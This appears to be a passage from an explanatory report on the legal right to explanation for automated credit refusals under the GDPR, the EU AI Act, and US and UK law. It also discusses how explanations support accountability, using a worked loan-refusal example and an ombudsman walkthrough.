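### What this could mean for social transparency

None of these experiments tested records of how colleagues had dealt with earlier AI advice. Such records could plausibly help, because an officer can learn something new and easy to check from a colleague's note. For example, an officer who learns that the lender will ignore missed payments if the applicant has a hospital letter can ask the applicant for one.

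But a note about an earlier applicant is also an example, and examples made people in the bird experiment more likely to abandon a right answer. Long or vague notes would take effort to check, so busy officers might look only at whether their colleagues had accepted the score.

The pricing interviews can't show which effect is larger. A test on old applications with known outcomes could, if researchers counted separately how often the notes led officers to correct wrong decisions and how often to abandon right ones.

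## What does the law require an explanation to contain?

Laws on explanation mostly protect the people a decision affects. In the EU, someone refused a loan by a computer can demand an explanation of how the system used their data to reach its result, and it must be clear enough to help them challenge the refusal. American lenders must give every applicant they refuse the main reasons, but need not say what would have changed the decision. None of these laws requires a particular explanation method, such as SHAP, so lenders have to judge which methods meet the legal standard.

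### What the GDPR says

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Here that is the lender. Article 13 applies when the lender collects data from the applicant, and Article 14 when it gets the data from someone else. Article 15 lets the applicant ask for information later, including after a refusal.

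All three articles use the same wording. The lender must disclose any automated decision-making, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences of the decision-making for the person. Article 12 adds that the information must be concise, easy to understand and in plain language.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the applicant involve a human, express a point of view and contest the decision. The applicant could then explain that both missed payments happened during a hospital stay.

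None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation of a decision. Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Its examples of such decisions include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but do not create rights on their own.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

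Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contained only a "right to be informed". The legislators had put the explanation in the recital but left it out of Article 22. Article 15 also repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, which apply before a decision is made, so "the logic involved" could mean only how the system works in general. On this reading, the lender could tell a refused applicant only that it considers income, missed payments and debt.

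Critics replied that the right to contest a decision is worth little to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's version of this argument: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors."

EU courts consider a law's wording, purpose and context. Wachter and colleagues had the better argument on wording and their critics on purpose, so the outcome was hard to predict until a case reached the EU's highest court.

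### A €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract. An automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it. The judgment describes how long she then spent trying to find out why.

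The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company appealed, claiming that a trade secret meant it did not have to disclose more. It had told CK her score and said that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had complied, although the company had provided nothing new, and CK went to court again.

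The information she had received also showed that she had very good credit, even though the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had produced with the same calculation in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

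The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. Like the critics, it reasoned that people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it. Wachter and colleagues' conclusion about what the GDPR guarantees therefore no longer holds, though they were right that recital 71 is not itself a source of rights. The Court based the right on Article 15 and used the recital to interpret that article.

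### Why a formula is not enough

The Court said that the explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data the system used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller must explain the system even if it is complicated.

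The expert wanted enough detail for CK to check the calculation, whereas the Court wanted an explanation she could understand. These aims can conflict, as faithfulness and brevity often do. The Court objected to complex formulas but did not forbid controllers to share simple ones. The lender's three weights would probably be acceptable with a sentence or two explaining what they mean, while three hundred weights would not.

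The words "actually applied" also require an explanation to be faithful to the procedure used. If a lender used LIME to explain a refusal based on a neural network's output, but had never checked how well LIME's surrogate model matched the network, it would find it hard to show that its explanation met this requirement. The judgment itself doesn't discuss surrogates.

For credit profiles like CK's, the Court suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and is practical for lenders, but it lets them choose among several true counterfactuals. A lender that mentioned only an applicant's missed payments might satisfy a court, though the income needed for approval would be more useful to an applicant who plans to reapply.

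The Court treated the accuracy of the data as a separate matter. Article 15 entitles people to see their personal data, so an applicant who suspects that the lender recorded a missed payment by mistake can ask for the record. If the score CK received differed from the one that led to the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

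The applicant may therefore never see a secret formula, but the company can no longer decide alone whether it must stay secret. An authority that had the lender's formula could also check that it gives this applicant a score of 1, which the applicant could not do from a short explanation.

A good explanation of a simple formula can reveal nearly all of it. If applicants learned how their score would change with each input, they would know all three weights, which an outsider could also find with three queries. The lender would then have a real secret to protect and a strong reason to give as few counterfactuals as possible.

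### When is a score a decision?

The phone company refused CK a contract using Dun & Bradstreet's assessment. An earlier judgment, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), dealt with this arrangement. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises the judgment as holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

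Without this rule, an applicant could easily end up with no explanation. A lender that bought its scores could say it didn't know how the agency had calculated them, and the agency could say it hadn't refused anybody.

*SCHUFA* is less helpful when a lender calculates its own scores and a loan officer makes the final decision. If the officer really considers the file, the decision is not solely automated and the duty to explain the logic may not apply. It is less clear whether the decision is solely automated if the officer approves whatever the model approves. The experiments on overreliance suggest that many officers would fall somewhere between these two cases, and an applicant cannot tell how much the officer relied on the model.

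In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, partly to make clear that a company may automate a decision it needs for a contract even if a person could have made it. The original text was still in force in September 2026, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, an online copy of the law. The AI Omnibus, which the EU adopted in July 2026, amended the AI Act and the regulations on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR.

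### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a person makes the decision with a computer's help. Under the current text of *Article 86*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, anyone subject to a decision can ask for an explanation if the decision relies on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in that person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The request goes to the deployer, here the lender, rather than the company that built the model.

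The high-risk systems are those in Annex III of the Act. According to the National Law Review, the list includes AI for credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement. Article 86 does not cover one group on the list. The law firm Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* describes this group as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the water supply.

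Article 86 requires the lender to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Most explanation methods do not fully cover the system's role. SHAP can show how the formula reached a score of 1, but not whether the loan officer followed the score, questioned it or never looked at the file. The records proposed in work on social transparency would contain that information. Article 86 does not require such records, but a lender without any might struggle to explain the system's role honestly.

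Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC takes this to mean that it gives way whenever the GDPR's right to an explanation applies. According to an opinion piece for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, the new right may have limited effect because the older one overshadows it. That seems right for fully automated refusals, but it is less convincing when a lender's officers make the final decision, since the GDPR may give those applicants no explanation.

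BEUC wants the explanation to help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to the authorities. It also wants lenders to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly when they refuse one. These would be useful additions, but Article 86 sets no deadline and requires an explanation only on request, so BEUC is asking for official guidelines to add them.

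### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus delays only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Many summaries say more broadly that the Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), published before the Omnibus, also gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86.

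The right already exists on paper, but it may have little effect for now because the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. A lender could therefore argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already lists credit assessment.

The other obstacle is Article 111, which the Omnibus rewrote. It exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Every credit model now in use fits that description, so a literal reading would leave a refused applicant without the right today, and could still do so in 2029 if the lender used the same unchanged model. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. The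 Omnibus's preamble explains the exemption mainly as a way to give the makers of AI systems more time, which might persuade a court to read it more narrowly.

Until a court or the Commission settles this, a refused applicant has a much safer claim under the GDPR, at least if the decision was automated.

### Refusing credit in the United States and Britain

American law on credit refusals is older and applies whether or not the decision was automated. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. If the lender used a credit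 report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons it gives. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who only just passed. Both methods are simple forms of feature attribution, with different reference groups.

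The choice of comparison group can change the reasons. Compared with all applicants, the refused applicant lost points only for missed payments, so the lender would list only those. If the people who only just pass earn 50,000 on average, the applicant would be two points behind them on income, and the lender could list income as well. Both letters would be lawful, but the applicant could infer that a higher income might help only from the letter that lists income. Under the commentary, the lender also need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

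Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK GDPR, as Eduverse notes. The new articles cover significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and allow them more freely than EU law does unless they rely on sensitive data such as health records. The lender must still give the person information about the decision and allow them to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The articles do not specify how detailed the information has to be, and the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment does not bind British courts, so the minimum is less clear than in the EU.

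### The duties compared

| Law | Which decisions | Who receives the information | When | What they must learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Solely automated, with significant effects | Everyone whose data the lender uses | When the lender collects the data, or soon after getting them from someone else | The logic involved and the likely consequences |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The same | Anyone who asks the lender or scoring agency | On request, before or after the decision | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result |
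| AI Act, Article 86 | Those that rely on a high-risk system in Annex III, even if a person decides | An affected person who asks the deployer | After the decision | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US credit law | Any refusal of credit | The applicant | Within 30 days of a completed application, or later on request | The specific principal reasons |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant, without meaningful human involvement | The person the decision affects | After the decision | Information about the decision and how to challenge it |

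### What the lender could write

The same refusal could lead to very different letters. These are illustrations of the legal minimum or a little more, and a court might ask for changes. Before anyone applies, a lender that decides automatically could meet the GDPR's first duty with a notice on its application form:

> Our computer system decides whether to offer you a loan. It gives you a score based on your income, your debts and any missed payments. A higher income raises your score, debts lower it, and missed payments lower it more. If your score is too low, we will refuse the loan.

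After the refusal, the applicant could ask for an explanation under Article 15:

> Our system gave you a score of 1, and we approve scores of 3 or more. It based the score on your income of 40,000, your debt of 10,000 and your two missed payments. The missed payments took six points off your score. We would have approved the loan if you had missed one payment instead of two, or if you had earned 50,000. You can send us more information, contest the decision, or ask a member of staff to review it.

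If a loan officer made the decision, the lender could answer a request under Article 86 like this:

> A computer model scored your application, and a loan officer made the final decision. The model gave you 1 point, and we normally require 3. The officer checked your file, agreed that two missed payments made the loan too risky, and saw no reason for an exception.

The American letter could be much shorter:

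> We cannot approve your application. The principal reason is the number of payments you have missed on other debts.

In Britain, the lender would have to say that the decision was automated and how to challenge it, but might include less about the score:

> We made this decision automatically, mainly because of your missed payments. You can comment on the decision, ask for a person to review it, or contest it.

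The applicant learns only from the Article 15 reply that a higher income would have changed the result. Only the Article 86 reply describes what the loan officer did, and it would have been the natural place to mention whether the officer knew about the hospital stay.

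## Does an explanation make anyone accountable?

An explanation can show that a lender refused someone because of two missed payments. For the lender to be accountable, somebody also has to ask whether the refusal was right and be able to act on the answer. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about public authority in the European Union, but the definition also fits a lender that answers to an ombudsman.

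The definition excludes much of what people call accountability. A lender that publishes its formula is transparent but not yet accountable to anyone, because nobody in particular has to examine the formula. Consulting customers before the model goes into use doesn't count either, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done. Sanctions need only be possible, and someone other than the forum can impose them. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anybody, but Bovens notes that they can be very effective at getting people redress.

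A refused applicant is rarely a forum in this sense, because they can question the lender and form a judgement but usually need someone else to impose consequences.

### What a forum can learn from each explanation

| Explanation | What a forum can learn | What it still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | How the lender scores everybody | Who chose the weights, and why |
| Feature attribution | Missed payments took six points off the score, compared with the average applicant | Whether they ought to count for six points |
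| Counterfactual | One missed payment fewer would have led to approval | Whether the lender set the threshold in a fair place |
| Similar past case | Whether the lender treated a comparable applicant differently | Whether it had a good reason |
| Surrogate rule | A rough pattern in the lender's decisions | Whether the pattern holds for this applicant |
| 4W record | Which officer accepted or overrode the score, when, and for what stated reason | How the model produced the score, and whether the stated reason was the real one |

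The first five rows mostly concern a model and its outputs, whereas Bovens's definition concerns an actor's conduct. The lender's conduct includes choosing the three inputs, setting the weight for missed payments and deciding whether officers may override a score. An attribution explains the score and is evidence of what those choices led to, but it doesn't name who made them or justify the score.

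A 4W record comes closer to making someone accountable because it describes what a person did and why. But if an officer writes "score too low" and nobody asks about it, the officer has given a reason without being accountable for it.

In the British framework that Mittelstadt describes, explanations of responsibility cover who develops, manages and uses a system, and how people can obtain redress. No explanation method can extract this information from a model, so somebody in the organisation has to write it down.

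### Seeing inside a system

Ananny and Crawford argued in 2016 that the ideal of transparency rests on false assumptions. Murray-Rust and colleagues report three of them: that seeing is the same as knowing, that a system stays the same while people look at it, and that the people looking have power instead of being subject to it.

All three can fail in the case of the refused loan. The applicant could read that each missed payment deducts three points without learning why the lender chose that number. The lender may have changed the formula since the refusal. And even an applicant who understands the formula cannot make the lender reconsider. Ananny and Crawford want people to examine how a system's human and technical parts fit together, as well as looking inside it.

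The argument is strongest against transparency on its own. A regulator with a date-stamped copy of the formula, the documents behind it and the power to order changes would not rely on any of the three assumptions.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, where the two sides have opposing interests. One of their examples of an adversarial setting is a refused loan. The bank knows the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has a reason to choose one that is hard to contest.

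It can do this without lying. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with people who, on average, earned 60,000, had missed two payments and owed nothing. Their average score is 12 − 6 − 0 = 6, the same as the average applicant's.

| Input | Contribution compared with the average applicant | Contribution compared with the chosen group |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | −4 |
| Missed payments | −6 | 0 |
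| Debt | +1 | −1 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

Both columns are correct, but an applicant who saw only the second would think the problem was income and would have no reason to mention the hospital.

Bordt and colleagues show the same effect on a small artificial dataset, where changing the reference group moved almost all of the SHAP attribution from one input to another. In the German Credit Dataset, which has 20 features for predicting credit risk, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations to choose from for each person under a common type of black-box model. Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each.

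In their most striking example, they trained one classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy and another of the same type on random labels, which cannot teach it anything useful. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so an outsider could not have used them to find out whether a model had learned anything.

These demonstrations on standard datasets show what a lender could do, but not how often lenders do it. A choice of 100 counterfactuals can help the applicant if the lender looks for one the applicant can act on, and Bordt and colleagues accept that a wide choice is useful when both sides want the same thing. If the lender's simple formula is public, the applicant can also redo the calculation with a different comparison group, which is impossible with a secret neural network.

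### Who gets the blame

An explanation might also change whom people hold responsible. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that post hoc explanations can shift blame from a system's designers to the algorithm or the people it affects.

People blame the algorithm because a system that gives reasons can seem to act on them, and people blame those who act on bad reasons. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. A company could take advantage of this by telling customers that "the system" refused them. Lima and colleagues call this way of distancing oneself from a questionable decision "agency laundering", a term they take from Rubel and others.

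People affected by a decision get blamed for it because some explanations seem to put them in control. A counterfactual explanation implies that a loan applicant could have got the loan by earning 50,000, so if they are refused again, it may look like their own fault. But they may not have that control, as in Lima and colleagues' example of an applicant who is told only that they don't have enough collateral.

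Lima and colleagues also mention the people who use the system, but leave most of the question of their role to future work. An applicant angry about being refused a loan would probably blame the loan officer first, because the officer is much closer to the refusal than the team that set the system's weights.

The argument is plausible, but Lima and colleagues ran no experiment of their own to test it. The blame studies they cite show that people blame AI systems with or without explanations. Researchers could test the argument directly by describing the same unfair refusal to two groups, giving only one group an explanation, and asking both whom they blame. There is also some evidence against part of the argument. Ehsan and colleagues mention studies that found little sign that explanations make users feel more in control of an AI system. Applicants may therefore be less easily fooled than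 Lima and colleagues fear, although onlookers could still blame the applicants.

Policy can have a similar effect. In *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023) warn that when governments rely on better "AI literacy", they may leave scrutiny to individuals, who then have to learn about the systems they meet, keep up with changes and take action. The refused applicant would have to notice that the lender had picked a convenient comparison group, which hardly anyone could do.

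### Checks that do not depend on the lender's account

Bordt and colleagues propose giving examiners independent access to the model. To check whether a lender's explanations match its decisions at all, an examiner must be able to submit test cases to the model. But with that access, she may as well ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for example by measuring on her own dataset whether it treats two groups differently. Access to the source code and training data would allow more powerful tests, but she would still have no uniquely correct explanation to compare with the lender's.

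This makes explanations redundant for the examiner, but the applicant has no such access and still needs one to judge whether calling in an examiner is worthwhile. Uncovering the problem with the hospital stay also required someone to complain, because the formula has no input for illness and every test of the model would have shown it working as intended.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, are more optimistic about explanation. They want an explanation to answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases ended differently. They think a company can usually answer these questions about an AI system without revealing how it works. For instance, to find out whether race affected a loan decision, someone could change only the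 applicant's recorded race and run the model again.

That is very close to the direct testing Bordt and colleagues recommend. The two groups disagree about whether to call it explanation or an alternative to explanation, but accountability depends on who chooses and runs the test.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also treat explanation as only one legal tool among several. Statistical evidence can show that a lender approves more men than women in similar circumstances, even if each refusal comes with a reasonable explanation, but it can't show whether a particular refusal was wrong. Mathematical proof works for encryption and can work for a lottery, but proving that a model makes good lending decisions would require a precise definition of a good decision, which nobody has. In some areas, the law doesn't need an explanation. Under American product liability law, someone injured by a badly designed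 product can claim damages without showing how the manufacturer arrived at the design. Under a similar rule for loans, applicants wouldn't have to argue about attributions, but legislators would have to define a wrongful refusal.

They would not demand an explanation for everything, because producing one takes time and money. They say society expects one when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when knowing about a mistake would be useful, and when there is reason to suspect a mistake. The refused loan meets all three conditions once the applicant mentions the hospital.

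A regulator could also answer Bordt and colleagues by fixing the explanation method in advance, including the algorithm, its settings and the comparison group. American guidance on credit refusals already describes acceptable comparison groups. Bordt and colleagues would object that no method is more correct than all the others. That objection seems weak against a procedural rule, since even an arbitrary method would stop the lender from choosing a new comparison group for each complaint. Their point about models is harder to answer, because the lender could still choose, from several equally accurate models, the one whose explanations suit it best.

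All of these checks need records. Mittelstadt uses "traceability" for the information someone needs to investigate a system later, and points out that nobody can compute an explanation afterwards without it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that human decisions differ in this respect. A doctor can usually say something about a diagnosis months later, but an AI system keeps only what its designers chose to store.

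Lima and colleagues recommend keeping a wider set of records, an approach called reviewability that they take from Cobbe and others. The records start with commissioning, when the lender decides what the model is for and considers whom it might harm. They then cover how people built and tested the model, how the lender used it, and any later investigation. The lender would write most of these records itself, so outsiders need to be able to check them. Lima and colleagues also want designers to prefer interpretable models, partly because these keep attention on the designers' own choices. They want binding regulation as well, because companies could voluntarily adopt explanations to avoid stricter rules.

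### Colleagues' notes as an audit trail

Tests of a model don't show what the officer did with the score, but social transparency could add that to the record. Reviewers could compare the notes on similar applications and ask why one officer made an exception and another did not.

But the people in the record are mostly those with the least power. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe Heald's distinction between upwards transparency, where superiors can watch their subordinates, and downwards transparency, where people can see what those who make decisions about them are doing. A file of officers' names and reasons mainly provides upwards transparency. A new officer's name might appear on 40 refusals, while the name of whoever set the penalty for missed payments appears nowhere, because the 4W cover only what happens once a user receives the AI's output.

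The lender could fix this by recording its design decisions in the same way, noting who set the penalty at three points, when, and why. This would take little work, since such decisions are much rarer than loan applications.

Officers might also write for the auditor instead of for their colleagues. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that having to explain a decision can improve or worsen it. American law doesn't make juries explain their verdicts, partly for fear that public pressure would lead them to popular but legally wrong ones. A nervous officer may likewise find it safest to accept every score and write "followed the model". One of Ehsan and colleagues' participants said that new security analysts always escalate alerts because they are afraid. We can't tell from the interviews whether keeping a permanent file of their reasons would make this worse, because no participant had to write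 comments for an auditor.

Accountability also depends on who controls access. Participants suggested that each team should decide how much the rest of the organisation could see. This would help protect colleagues' privacy, but a team under review should not decide what its auditor sees.

### From complaint to remedy

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen's description of what holding someone to account involves. People have to establish the facts, work out what caused the outcome and who was responsible, apply standards to the conduct and the reasons given for it, and be able to impose sanctions. Holding someone to account for the refused loan would require all of this.

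Suppose the applicant sends the lender a letter from the hospital and complains. The lender replies that it applied its formula correctly, so the applicant goes to an ombudsman.

| Step | Evidence needed | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The applicant decides to complain | The main reason for the refusal and the data behind it | An attribution or counterfactual, and the applicant's own papers |
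| 2. The ombudsman checks the facts | The payment history and the dates of the hospital stay | The lender, the credit agency and the hospital |
| 3. The ombudsman reconstructs the score | The stored inputs, the version of the formula and the threshold | The lender's logs, and a fresh run of the formula |
| 4. The ombudsman asks what the officer did | Whether the officer knew about the hospital stay and was allowed to override the score | The 4W record, staff rules and an interview |
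| 5. The ombudsman finds out who made the rule | Who set the penalty, and whether they considered illness | Design documents and minutes of meetings |
| 6. The ombudsman judges the lender's conduct | A standard of fair treatment, and comparable cases | Law, industry codes and earlier rulings |
| 7. Somebody puts things right | The authority to reopen the case or change the rule | The lender's management, a regulator or a court |

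In step 3 the ombudsman gets a score of 1, as the lender said. Without the two missed payments, the score would be 7. The explanation was therefore faithful, and the case now depends on whether those payments should have counted.

In step 4 the officer's note reads "score too low". Suppose the staff rules forbid anyone to override a score below 2. The officer then had no choice, but investigators who read only the note would mistake the decision for carelessness and blame the wrong person.

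In step 5 the ombudsman finds minutes of a meeting at which the lender's risk team discussed ignoring payments missed through illness. The team rejected the idea because checking hospital letters would cost too much. No explanation method could have recovered this discussion from the formula, but the minutes show the ombudsman whose decision needs justifying.

The lender can now defend that decision, perhaps reasonably, by arguing that people who miss payments repay less often, whatever the cause. It can't test this with its own data, because it never recorded why anyone missed a payment. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out a similar problem with discrimination, since checking that a model doesn't penalise people for a characteristic requires collecting data on that characteristic. Here that means health records, which a lender has good reasons not to keep, so the ombudsman has to reach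 a judgement without them.

If the ombudsman upholds the complaint, the lender could ignore the two payments and approve the loan. This would help one applicant but leave the formula unchanged. To help the other applicants, the lender would have to change the formula or the rule on overrides, then review past refusals. An ombudsman may only be able to recommend these steps, in which case a regulator or the lender's directors would have to require them.

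Current explanation methods cover the first step fairly well and help with the third. Social transparency covers part of the fourth, and documentation approaches such as reviewability could cover the fifth if the lender kept honest records. The sixth and seventh steps need an institution that has access to the evidence, a standard to apply, and either its own powers or the support of someone who has them. The earlier steps also partly depend on that institution, because a lender that never expects a review has little reason to keep the minutes or choose the less convenient comparison group.
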